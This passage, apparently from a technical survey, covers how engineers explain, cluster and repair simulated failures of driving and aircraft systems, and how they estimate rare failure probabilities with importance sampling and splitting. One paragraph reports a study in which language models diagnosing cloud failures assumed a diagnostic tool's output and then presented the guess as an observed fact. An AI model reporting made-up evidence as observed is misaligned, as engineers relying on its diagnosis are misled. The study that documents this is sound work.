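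The first two formulas describe the failures well. In one, the car under test starts its turn based on the other car's initial speed and doesn't allow for a sharp increase. In the other, it relies on the turn signal. An engineer who reads either formula knows roughly where to look. Corso and Kochenderfer could also name the cause because they knew the rules the car follows, which the formula alone doesn't give.

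A formula's failure rate also doesn't show how often the failure would happen. Both formulas produce collisions nearly every time, but under the disturbance model a toggled turn signal at the first step is about a thousand times more common than two major accelerations in a row.

With the third starting position, five out of six runs that satisfy the formula end safely. Since only the disturbances differ between runs, whether the cars collide must depend on details of the disturbances that the formula doesn't specify. The formula is still much better than the baseline at producing collisions, but it doesn't fully describe what causes them.

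The crosswalk formulas reproduce the failure perfectly but leave its cause unclear. Over the three seconds before the collision, accelerations of 0.019 and −0.026 m/s² move the pedestrian less than 15 centimetres from where they would have been at constant speed. The car covered the 35 metres to the crosswalk in the three seconds it would take at its initial speed, so on average it hadn't slowed down. Corso and Kochenderfer read the formula as a specific acceleration that brings the pedestrian into the street just as the car passes. It could equally mean that the pedestrian walks normally and the car fails to stop, which would be far more serious. To tell which is right, someone has to rerun the simulation with an acceleration of exactly zero, and then with other small values.

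The odd precision may come from the score. Holding a disturbance close to its most probable value makes each trajectory more probable, as the four quiet steps did above, whether or not the exact value matters. If the collision happened at every value in a range, such as "between −0.1 and 0.1", the range would be more informative. The grammar allows ranges, but the score does not favor the widest range in which the collision still happens.

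### Can people read the formulas?

Corso's thesis, *Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, presents these formulas as a way to understand why a failure occurred. Corso and Kochenderfer used interpretability as one of their three measures of success, but they judged it themselves, as is normal in the field. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann examined 25 papers that claimed people could interpret temporal logic, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone except its authors.

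They then tested it on 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and proving what a system does. Each participant saw positions from a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and STL rules for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win the game for blue, no plan could obey the rules, or some plan could obey them and still lose. Each participant answered 30 questions and earned more for each correct answer.

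Participants answered correctly 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rule sets were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The errors matter for safety because participants tended to approve the rules. They were usually right when the rules were valid and usually wrong when the rules allowed blue to lose, perhaps because they stopped after finding one winning plan. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

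Siu and colleagues showed participants the rules as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English but weren't significantly more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main difficulty. The rules were short, at 17 to 49 symbols, and length had no significant effect on accuracy within that range.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance with active learning, a standard teaching method. The task remained hard, as their subtitle, "Even When Showing Your Work", indicates.

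People have done better on other tasks. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports a study in which people with no training in logic used a tool called ASQ-IT to ask for examples of an agent's behaviour through simple temporal-logic queries. They matched queries to descriptions of behaviour, choosing from four options each time, and the researchers called the results highly encouraging. Some participants found the instructions hard at first but improved with practice. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students and researchers who knew temporal logic decided whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those participants did better than the ones in Siu and colleagues' own study, but they too had more trouble when the events didn't satisfy the formula.

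Engineers have to do both tasks when they use failure descriptions. To understand one collision, an engineer only has to match a formula to a run, which people seem able to do when the formula is simple. To decide whether a repair deals with every run that satisfies the formula, the engineer has to reason about all of those runs at once, as in the capture-the-flag experiment. A reviewer with the same tendency to approve would accept repairs that cover only the obvious cases.

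Siu and colleagues suggest showing example runs next to each formula, and asking people to choose the valid specification from several instead of approving a single one. Corso and Kochenderfer's method already generates runs from the formula, so showing examples would be easy. Adding a few runs that just miss the formula and end safely would show people where the formula stops applying. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), language models write a short explanation linking each part of a requirement to part of its formula, and the researchers also discuss software that draws formulas as timelines. These aids need testing on people before anyone relies on them, because plain English helped so little in the capture-the-flag experiment.

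### Sorting failures into groups

One formula describes one kind of failure, but a search may return hundreds of failures. Engineers first need to know how many different problems these represent. To find out, the team that tested a commercial driving stack used principal component analysis, which condenses many numbers into a few patterns. A decision tree describes each group of failures in words.

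An ordinary decision tree sorts cases by asking yes-or-no questions about single numbers, such as "is the speed below 10?". This works poorly for events that unfold over time, because the same manoeuvre may come three seconds earlier in one run than in another. In *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) therefore let each question be a temporal-logic expression, such as, in words, "at some point, an advisory is active and the pilot is responding". Their program writes this wording automatically by attaching an English phrase to each rule of the expressions' grammar.

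At every branch, the program looks for the expression $e$ with the lowest cost

$$w_1 I_G + w_2 N_e$$

where $I_G$ measures how mixed the two resulting groups are and $N_e$ is the number of parts in the expression. A group in which half the cases are failures contributes 0.5 to $I_G$, and a group of only failures or only safe runs contributes nothing. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much accuracy the program will give up for a shorter question. Corso and Kochenderfer's score has no counterpart to the second term.

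Lee and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 simulated encounters from stress tests of a prototype of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for airliners. Of these, 863 were near collisions, in which the aircraft broke the 500-foot rule. Each encounter consisted of 77 quantities recorded once a second for 50 seconds, or 3,850 values. The questions in the resulting trees averaged between five and six symbols.

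Over 20 random divisions of the data, the trees classified 95.9% of unseen encounters correctly, but always answering "safe" would be right in 91.4% of cases. A fairer measure is the average of the share of near collisions recognised and the share of safe encounters recognised. The trees scored 91% on this measure, and always answering "safe" would score 50%.

One tree produced 16 groups, six of them made up of near collisions. Lee and colleagues described three:

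- In the first, one aircraft climbs or descends sharply towards the other about five seconds before they meet. Pilots take five seconds to respond to an advisory, so no reasonable system could prevent this. Pilots rarely manoeuvre so aggressively in real operations.
- In another, the aircraft cross in altitude and begin to separate, so the system withholds an alert that seems unnecessary. They then turn back towards each other, and the alert comes too late.
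- In a third, the aircraft cross in altitude after the system has issued its first advisory but before the pilot has reacted. When the pilots do follow their advisories, they bring the aircraft closer together.

This grouping helps an engineer who has 863 near collisions to go through. The engineer can set aside the last-minute manoeuvres and use the other two groups to consider when the system should alert and how quickly it should revise its advice. Lee and colleagues passed the results to the ACAS X developers, who used them to inform the design.

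The tree by itself only finds properties that separate near collisions from safe encounters, and such a property may be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause. For example, a late change of advisory could help identify near collisions because the system changes its advice when the aircraft are already too close. Lee and colleagues needed their knowledge of pilots and advisories to explain what went wrong in the groups. A group can also be very small, such as the one with last-minute manoeuvres, which contained only two encounters in that tree.

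### Changing one thing at a time

An analyst can test directly whether a disturbance mattered by removing it and running the simulation again. If a collision still happens without the sensor noise, for example, the noise wasn't needed. In *delta debugging*, a systematic version of this method, programmers repeat a failing test with parts of the input removed until only the parts needed for the failure are left. Shaw and colleagues describe a driving version that removes other road users from the scene.

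Removing disturbances one at a time can mislead an engineer when either of two is enough to cause the failure. In the third left-turn scenario, either a false turn signal or hard braking by the oncoming car can lead to a collision. If a run contains both, it may still end in a collision after the engineer removes either one, so it would look as if neither mattered.

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses such changes to look for causes both inside and outside the driving system. The method first replays an accident in a simulator. It then changes the surroundings, for example by moving, slowing or removing other vehicles, until it finds the smallest change that prevents the accident. Next, it compares the messages passed between the car's software modules in the accident and accident-free runs, and identifies the first module that behaved differently. Finally, it restores the original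 surroundings and looks for the smallest change to that module's settings that prevents the accident. The car has to behave as before until shortly before the accident, because otherwise the search could prevent every accident by keeping the car parked.

In one case, a driving system called LAV braked suddenly in a roundabout. Removing a red truck from the scene prevented this. LAV uses a neural network to estimate the probability that it should brake, and brakes whenever the estimate exceeds 0.1. The truck looked a little like a red traffic light, which pushed the estimate to about 0.2. With a higher threshold, LAV drove through the roundabout normally. This explanation identifies the object, the faulty perception and the line of code that made LAV brake at such a low estimate.

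Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, taken from earlier studies in which researchers had confirmed the causes. The accidents involved two driving systems, LAV and Baidu's Apollo. ROCAS found a setting responsible for the accidents in 10 of the 12 types. In one type, Apollo treated any vehicle slower than 0.99 m/s as stationary and collided with a car moving at 0.98 m/s.

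The two remaining types of failure involved no faulty setting. In one, other vehicles hit the car from the side or from behind. In the other, LAV had no feasible route and drifted into a kerb or plants. ROCAS still found an object whose position or presence determined whether the collision happened, but the driving system had no feature that could have helped avoid it.

The search for settings depends on access to the system's internals. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and comparing the modules' messages let ROCAS ignore an average of 86% of them. A search through all the settings found nothing within 12 hours. Feng and colleagues note that if the whole driving system is a single neural network, the method can identify only the object that triggered the accident. Developers who receive a component as a black box face the same limit, since they can learn what sets off a failure but have to ask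 the supplier why it happens.

The cause of a failure can also lie earlier than its description suggests. *Automata Models for Effective Bug Pattern Description* (2025) gives an example from online shopping, in which a faulty "remove from cart" operation corrupts the order but the program fails only at checkout. A description that must fit failing tests and exclude passing ones has to include the checkout, because tests that stop before checkout pass. It therefore doesn't direct anyone to the faulty operation. The paper proposes letting a description include runs that haven't failed yet but are bound to. The same problem arises in driving when a speed is misjudged three seconds before a crash, because a simulation that ends two seconds after the error records a safe run.

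### Explanations written by language models

Language models can read logs, source code and bug reports together and write an explanation in ordinary prose. The explanation is usually easy to read, but it may be wrong.

The best available evidence comes from driverless trucks that Volvo operates at mines and quarries. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) gave a team of language-model agents 12 past incidents whose repairs were already known. Each incident came with a short report, often with an inaccurate time, and several gigabytes of recorded data. Conventional software first extracted a timeline of relevant events. Several agents then analysed the timeline separately, each using a different established technique, and another agent rated their hypotheses. Explanations ranked higher if several agents had reached them independently.

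| Result over 12 incidents | Team of agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty file found | 10 | 8 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

Finding the right file was easier than explaining the failure. Two human experts judged the team's three highest-ranked explanations for each incident. One accepted an explanation in nine cases and the other in only four. In three cases the team had found the right code, but neither expert accepted its account of what went wrong. The timelines were useful even without a correct explanation. Both experts found that the timelines at least narrowed the search to the right area in eight cases. Twelve incidents from one company are too few to estimate success rates reliably. The experts also disagreed so much that a high acceptance rate from one of them would be weak evidence that the explanations are right.

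Seegers and colleagues saw in early trials that a single agent tended to adopt whatever cause the person reporting the incident had suggested. They therefore designed the system to remove the suggested cause from the report and show that cause to only one agent. In one incident, the single-agent system followed a misleading suggestion. In another, the suggestion was valuable, and only the agent that had seen it produced a fully correct explanation.

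The same weakness appears in cloud computing. Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, analysed 48,000 simulations in which language models diagnosed cloud failures, and sorted the reasoning errors into 16 kinds. Models rarely gave up an early theory, even when later evidence contradicted it. In another kind of error, a model couldn't run a diagnostic tool, so it assumed what the output would have been and then treated that assumption as an observed fact. An engineer who reads only the final explanation can't tell that the output was assumed.

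It is sensible to treat each explanation as a hypothesis and test it. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes a testing system for drones that must support every explanation with events and times from the log, offer alternatives where the evidence is ambiguous, and suggest new simulations that could prove the explanation wrong. So far this is a design without experiments. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a method that generates new driving tests from a known failure. It also treats the model's account of the cause as a hypothesis, and the final check is to run the tests. The accompanying discussion warns that, without evidence from the run, a model may simply base its explanation on the fault's label.

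Such checks are much easier in simulation than for Volvo's trucks, where the agents had only a recording. If a model attributes a simulated crash to a gust of wind four seconds in, an engineer can remove the gust and rerun the simulation.

### From explanation to repair

A setting that prevents an accident in a replay may still be a bad repair. In one of the accident types that Feng and colleagues studied, LAV stopped because it responded to the wrong traffic light. ROCAS prevented this by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. LAV would then brake for a light only when its network's confidence was above 90%, so it might well drive through some real red lights. In another type, Apollo did not pass between two stopped vehicles although there was enough room. ROCAS reduced the sideways margin Apollo keeps from obstacles from 0.6 to 0.2 metres, which gets the car through the gap but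 also brings it closer to everything else it passes.

Feng and colleagues checked for side effects. They made 200 test cases by slightly altering the original runs, and every changed configuration completed more of its missions than the original one. But cases so similar to the accidents are unlikely to include the situations in which a high braking threshold or a narrow margin would do harm. They also write that ROCAS can help to fine-tune settings but not to fix them, and that to understand the accident, a person still has to study how the software uses a setting.

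Automatic repair of ordinary software has the same problem. As Shaw and colleagues explain, a program that searches for a repair can produce one that passes all the available tests but causes faults elsewhere. They also cite Parnin and Orso, who found that tools that list suspicious lines of code don't always help programmers make repairs faster.

STL descriptions allow a better test of a repair than replaying the original collision. After changing how the car in the left-turn example uses turn signals, engineers can draw 500 new runs from the formula that previously produced collisions 99.4% of the time. If hardly any now fail, the repair covers many variations of the failure. The engineers then need a new search without the formula, because a car that relies less on turn signals may wait too long at junctions or set off when it would previously have waited.

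## How likely is failure, and what does it show if a search finds none?

A description of a failure doesn't show how often it would happen in service. Engineers can estimate that by drawing runs at random from the disturbance model and counting the share that fail, but the estimate stays rough until they have seen many failures. With a failure probability $P$ and $N$ runs, the typical relative error is

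$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{P\,N}}$$

*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that measuring a probability of $10^{-r}$ with an error of 10% takes about $10^{r+2}$ runs. The lunar lander in Delecki and colleagues' experiments missed its pad about once in 1.8 million landings, so measuring its failure probability that precisely would take about 180 million runs. A safer lander would need even more.

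### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws runs from a *proposal distribution* $q(\mathbf{x})$, in which failures are more common than in reality, and then corrects for the change. Each failing run gets a weight $w(\mathbf{x}) = p(\mathbf{x})/q(\mathbf{x})$ instead of counting as 1, so a failure that the proposal makes 500 times too common counts for a five-hundredth. The estimate is the sum of the failing runs' weights, divided by the number of all runs:

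$$P_{\text{fail}} \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \,:\, f(\mathbf{x}_i) \notin \psi} w(\mathbf{x}_i)$$

Take the left turn again, and suppose that the cars collide if and only if the oncoming car accelerates hard at the first of five steps. The failure probability is 0.001. A proposal could make that acceleration happen in half of all runs and leave the other four steps alone. Each collision then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 510 of 1,000 runs end in a collision, the estimate is

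$$\frac{510 \times 0.002}{1000} = 0.00102$$

The typical error with this proposal is about 3%. In 1,000 runs drawn from the disturbance model instead, engineers would see one collision on average, and more than a third of the time they would see none. They would need about a million such runs to reduce the typical error to 3%.

The estimate is correct on average for any proposal that can produce every possible failure. How much it varies from one attempt to the next depends on the proposal, and Corso and colleagues give the one that removes the variation entirely:

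$$q^*(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}}{P_{\text{fail}}}$$

In the left turn, this proposal would always make the oncoming car accelerate hard at the first step. Every run would end in a collision and have a weight of exactly 0.001, so a single run would give the correct failure probability. But engineers cannot compute $q^*$ in advance, because its formula contains $P_{\text{fail}}$, which they are trying to estimate, and they can only find out which trajectories fail by simulating them. Practical methods therefore approximate $q^*$ in stages. DiFS also targets $q^*$, since $q^*$ is the disturbance model restricted to failures.

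### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method chooses its proposal from a family of simple distributions, such as bell curves, by adjusting a few parameters $\theta$. It looks for the member of the family closest to $q^*$:

1. Start with a proposal close to the disturbance model.
2. Draw runs from the current proposal and simulate them.
3. Set a temporary threshold so that a fixed share of the runs, usually between 1% and 20%, count as failures.
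4. Fit new parameters to those runs, giving each one its weight $p/q$. In symbols, choose the $\theta$ that maximises the sum of $\frac{p(\mathbf{x}_i)}{q(\mathbf{x}_i;\,\theta_k)} \log q(\mathbf{x}_i;\,\theta)$ over them, where $\theta_k$ stands for the current parameters.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the threshold reaches the real failure level. Then draw new runs from the final proposal and compute the estimate.

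Suppose that a drone crashes if a gust from the right exceeds 4 standard deviations, and that gusts follow a bell curve centred on zero. This happens about 3.2 times in 100,000 runs. The method keeps the width of the bell curve and moves only its centre, using the strongest 10% of gusts in each round:

| Round | Centre of the proposal | Threshold | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
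| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4 (a crash) | 4.23 |

With the final proposal, 59% of runs end in a crash. Engineers can draw 10,000 runs from it and estimate the crash probability with a typical error of about 2%. Random testing would take about 70 million runs to reach the same accuracy.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no family of distributions. It treats a rare failure as a chain of less rare events, each one closer to failure than the last. With falling safety levels $\epsilon_1 > \epsilon_2 > \dots > \epsilon_K$, where $\epsilon_K$ is the failure level and $c(\mathbf{x})$ measures how safe a run is,

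$$P_{\text{fail}} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(c(\mathbf{x}) < \epsilon_k \mid c(\mathbf{x}) < \epsilon_{k-1}\big)$$

The first level has no condition, because every run starts above it. If there are four levels and one run in ten passes each, the failure probability is $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. A program could find this as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 runs from the disturbance model and sort them by how close the cars came.
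2. Keep the closest 100 and discard the rest. The largest gap among the 100, say 6 metres, becomes the first level.
3. Copy the 100 survivors until there are 1,000 runs again. Change each copy in a series of small random steps, accepting only changes that keep the gap below 6 metres and following the disturbance model in how often it accepts them.
4. Keep the closest 100 of the new runs, which sets the next level at perhaps 3 metres.
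5. Repeat until the level reaches a collision, then multiply the shares that passed.

With one random step per copy, this takes 4,000 simulations. Engineers would most likely see no collision in 4,000 random runs. In practice, each copy needs many steps, or the 1,000 runs remain near-duplicates of 100. Corso and colleagues write that splitting works better than the cross-entropy method for long lists of disturbances.

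### Speed-ups in experiments

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) applies importance sampling to whole stretches of traffic. The simulated vehicles around the car under test normally behave as human drivers do in recorded data. At dangerous moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most critical vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, and the importance-sampling weights correct for the changed probability.

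Such a network is hard to train because most traffic is uneventful. "Dense" learning deletes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins the rest. In a preliminary experiment, the network controlled eight vehicles and received a reward for each crash. Dense learning removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which used all the data, made no progress.

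The main simulation used 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway. The car under test crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 drives in the hostile traffic and about 1.6 of every 10 million in normal traffic. After weighting, the crash rate from hostile traffic matched the rate from normal traffic, which the researchers had measured by simulating 234 million normal drives. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives in normal traffic and 91,000 in hostile traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. This comparison excludes the computation used to train the network, but the same trained traffic also made testing a second driving system about 1,000 times faster than it would have been in normal traffic.

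They then put a real car on two test tracks and fed simulated vehicles to its software as if they were on the road. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. By their calculation, this would have taken more than 20 million drives on each track in normal traffic. That many drives are impractical, so trust in the track results depends on the agreement found in simulation. The experiments varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, but not conditions such as weather.

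*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that improves on splitting. The method replaces each hard level with a gradual penalty on safe runs, and increases this penalty from stage to stage. It also moves runs towards failure using *gradients*, which describe how a small change in each disturbance affects safety. A neural network reshapes the distributions so that neighbouring stages overlap more, which makes the estimated ratio between them more accurate.

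All methods had the same number of simulations on each problem, between 50,000 and 100,000. The errors in the table are root mean squared relative errors over ten trials.

| System | Failure probability | Random testing | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
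| Rocket landing, second design | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing car, AttentionAgentRacer | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing car, WorldModelRacer | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Other researchers had formally verified the hill-climbing car's controller for a range of starting positions, provided the car started at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, and it failed 16 times in a million. The two racing systems had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, so comparing averages would not have shown that one was over twice as likely to fail badly.

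Splitting did worse than random testing on the hill because the failures lie in a thin, oddly curved region that is hard to explore in small steps. Even neural bridge sampling had errors of more than 30% on three of the five systems. Its advantage grows as failures become rarer. In a separate test problem, random testing was more efficient for failure probabilities above about one in a thousand.

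Few driving simulators can provide gradients. For the racing cars, where one simulation took up to a minute, Sinha and colleagues calculated gradients from a *surrogate model*, a fast statistical approximation fitted to earlier simulation runs.

Moss and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, built their method around a surrogate that predicts which conditions will cause a failure. The program chooses each new simulation to explore untested conditions, to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions more exactly, or to sample regions where failures are likely. Importance sampling then estimates the failure probability from the surrogate. The method requires only a record of whether the system failed in each simulation, not a measure of how close it came. Moss and colleagues used the method on a neural network that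 detects runways in images, and suggest using real flights to check a selection of the conditions that the surrogate predicts to be safe.

*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a surrogate model to choose the proposal distribution when each simulation takes a lot of computation. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines importance sampling with the nested levels used in splitting, for systems that have many disturbances and can fail in several separate ways.

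### Estimates that are precise and too low

These methods can underestimate the probability of failure when a system has several failure modes. Suppose the drone also crashes if a gust from the left exceeds 4 standard deviations. The true crash probability doubles to about 6.3 in 100,000. But the cross-entropy method, with its single bell curve centred on 4.23, would still give about 3.2 in 100,000, with an estimated error of about 2%.

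In principle the proposal can produce a gust from the left, so the estimate is still correct on average. But a crash caused by such a gust would occur about once in $10^{16}$ runs, with a weight of more than 100 billion, so it won't appear in any practical number of runs. The reported error is small because the program calculates it from the completed runs, which all agree.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can happen for a similar two-sided example and demonstrates it on a test problem with two failure regions. The cross-entropy method with one bell curve found only one region. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A mixture of two bell curves worked well, but engineers testing a black box don't know how many curves they need.

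The usual sign of a bad proposal is a few runs with very large weights. Corso and colleagues describe remedies such as limiting the weights or combining the estimate with one from random testing. But a missed failure mode contributes no runs, so it produces no large weights. Even if an engineer drew 1,000 of the drone's 10,000 runs from the disturbance model as a precaution, the chance of seeing at least one crash caused by a gust from the left would be only 3%.

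Errors can be far larger than a factor of two. In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) tested a driving system in a four-second lane change with realistic sensor errors. They estimated how often the system would break each of four traffic rules and compared the estimates with a reference from 100,000 random simulations.

| Rule | Reference | 250 random runs | Cross-entropy | Splitting |
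|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.012 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0088 |
| No unnecessary braking | 0.0020 | 0 | 8 × 10⁻²² | 0.0015 |
| Don't hold up traffic | 0.0036 | 0 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0047 |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.00005 | 0 | 0 | 0.00035 |

The cross-entropy method, with a neural network as its proposal, estimated that the car would brake unnecessarily less than once in $10^{21}$ runs, while the reference was once in 500. For the rule about holding up traffic, the proposal produced more violations as training went on, but the estimated probability of a violation kept falling because the proposal had learned to produce a small set of extremely unlikely ones. An engineer who watched only the number of failures would have thought the training was going well.

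Splitting did much better here. Innes and Ramamoorthy copied each surviving run up to the moment it passed the current level and simulated the rest afresh, so the copies soon diverged from the original. But for the rule broken least often, the estimate was seven times the reference value and varied widely between repetitions. The reference value is also uncertain, because it comes from only about five violations. The results also depended on how many runs the program discarded at each stage. If it discarded too few or too many, every surviving run could end up with the same safety score, and the method could not continue.

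Arief and colleagues' method aims for an upper bound on the failure probability instead of an exact value. It trains a neural network to separate safe disturbances from unsafe ones, then moves the boundary until the "unsafe" side must contain every real failure. It then uses importance sampling to estimate the probability that a disturbance falls on that side. If the network is poor, the bound is too high, which is safer than underestimating the risk.

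One test of the method used a car that follows a human driver for 60 seconds. For a crash rate of around one in 100 million, the method would take an estimated 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for random testing. But the guarantee requires that making a disturbance more extreme never turns a failure into a safe run. This is plausible when the driver in front brakes harder, but it doesn't hold in the left turn, where a faster oncoming car can make the car under test wait.

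Without such a guarantee, engineers can at least compare methods. In the car-following test, Arief and colleagues had no reference value, but two methods gave higher estimates than splitting and the simplest cross-entropy method. They took this as evidence that the lower estimates were wrong. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence that their estimates are right, because they may all have missed the same failure mode.

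### When no random run fails

If the failure probability is $p_0$, the chance that $N$ independent random runs all end safely is $(1-p_0)^N$. To show with 95% confidence that the probability is below $p_0$, engineers need enough runs to make this chance at most 5%:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)} \approx \frac{3}{p_0}$$

For $p_0 = 0.001$, this gives 2,995 runs without a failure. The 95% means that if the true probability of failure were 0.001 or higher, at most 5% of such test series would have no failures.

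Corso and colleagues' survey gives a different formula for this situation, based on Hoeffding's inequality:

$$\Pr\left[P_{\text{fail}} \ge p_0\right] \le 2e^{-2Np_0^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives about 1.84 million runs for the same claim. Both calculations are valid, but Hoeffding's inequality covers averages of any quantity between 0 and 1 and doesn't account for how little results vary when almost every run is safe. The number of runs it requires grows with $1/p_0^2$ instead of $1/p_0$. For a probability of one in a million, the exact calculation requires about 3 million runs and Hoeffding's inequality nearly 2 trillion. At $p_0 = 0.001$, an engineer using the survey's formula would plan over 600 times as many simulations as necessary and might wrongly conclude that the test was impossible.

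The survey also describes a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief about the failure probability and updates it after each run. If the prior treats every probability as equally likely, 2,994 safe runs are enough, almost the same number as in the exact calculation. A more optimistic prior belief lowers the number, but engineers then have to justify that belief.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* uses 2,000 random runs. If that many runs produce no failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 0.15% per run. A system that fails on average once in every 1,000 runs would get through 2,000 without a failure about 14% of the time. Feng, Sun and colleagues put the crash rate of average American drivers at about 1.9 per million miles. To show with the same confidence that a car does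 better, developers would need nearly 1.6 million miles of randomly drawn traffic without a crash, and more if even one crash occurred.

The bound applies only to the tested version of the system in the tested scenarios, and it assumes that the disturbance model is right.

### When a guided search finds nothing

Engineers can't apply the same calculation to 2,995 runs of a guided search. The formula raises the chance of a safe run to the power $N$, which is correct only if every run is an independent draw from the disturbance model. In a guided search, each run depends on the results of earlier ones, and all 2,995 may be small variations of one near miss.

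Suppose the oncoming car in the left turn causes a collision only by switching on a misleading turn signal, and that this happens in 1% of real encounters. Random testing would have a 95% chance of finding a collision within 299 runs. A search designed to reduce the gap between the cars might vary the oncoming car's acceleration for thousands of runs without ever switching on the signal, because the signal doesn't affect the gap until it causes a collision.

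A guided search may be far more thorough than random testing, but nobody can say how thorough it was on a new system. In the ARCH-COMP competition, GLLMPro did far better than random testing on one requirement and worse on another. A method's record on known problems gives some reason for confidence, but it can't be converted into a failure probability.

Importance sampling doesn't solve this problem, even when its runs are independent. If no run can have a weight above $W$, engineers who see no failures in $N$ runs can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about $3W/N$. Drawing one run in ten from the disturbance model guarantees that $W$ is at most 10. Engineers would then need about 30,000 runs to show that the probability is below 0.001, and the 3,000 ordinary random runs among them would have been enough by themselves. Without a limit on the weights, there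 is no bound. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses Hoeffding's and Bennett's inequalities to develop guarantees for importance sampling with a limited number of runs. Such guarantees make an estimate more trustworthy, but the proposal distribution still has to generate runs that fail.

A developer who wants both benefits can therefore use the guided search to look for failures and a separate set of random runs to obtain the bound.

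### Measuring how much a search has covered

Another way to judge a search that found nothing is to measure how much of the space of possible disturbances it tried. In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), staff at Volvo Cars rated 12 open questions about testing driving systems. One of the two rated highest was a related question, how to argue that testing is complete for an end-to-end system, in which learned software handles everything from sensor data to driving decisions. The researchers found only one paper on that question, compared with 16 on ways of testing such systems.

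Corso and colleagues describe two measures. *Dispersion* is the size of the largest gap, defined as the radius of the largest ball in the space of disturbance trajectories that contains no tested trajectory. If there are two disturbances, each on a scale from 0 to 1, 100 tests at the centres of a 10 by 10 grid leave no point more than 0.07 from a test. Because the largest gap is hard to compute, engineers can average over a grid of $n$ points with spacing $\delta$ instead:

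$$C_{\text{disp}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\delta} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\min(d_j, \delta)}{n}$$

Here $d_j$ is the distance from grid point $j$ to the nearest test. Coverage reaches 1 when every grid point has a test, so the result depends on the grid spacing the engineer chose.

*Star discrepancy* measures how evenly the tests are spread. For any box-shaped region $B$, it compares the region's share of the tests with its share of the volume:

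$$D(B) = \frac{\text{tests in } B}{\text{all tests}} - \frac{\text{volume of } B}{\text{total volume}}$$

The star discrepancy is the largest difference, over all the boxes, between a box's share of the tests and its share of the space. Coverage is 1 minus that number. If 90% of the tests fall in one half of the space, the discrepancy is at least 0.4 and the coverage is at most 0.6.

Both measures are useful with two or three disturbances but not with many. In Arief and colleagues' car-following test, ten values for each of the 15 driver actions make $10^{15}$ combinations. A three-second crosswalk run has ninety numbers, which make about $10^{27}$ combinations even with two values each. Any practical set of tests leaves nearly all of these combinations untried, so coverage on such a grid stays close to zero however good the search was. A coarser grid would give a higher figure, but each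 cell would contain very different runs.

For long runs, engineers can measure how much of the state space, such as positions and speeds, the simulation has reached, instead of how much of the disturbance space it has tried. But the disturbances may be unable to produce most of the possible states. If only 5% of the state space is reachable, coverage can't exceed 5%, and a tester waiting for 90% would never stop. Testers can instead stop when new tests no longer add much coverage, though this could mean either that the search has reached every state it can or that it keeps missing some.

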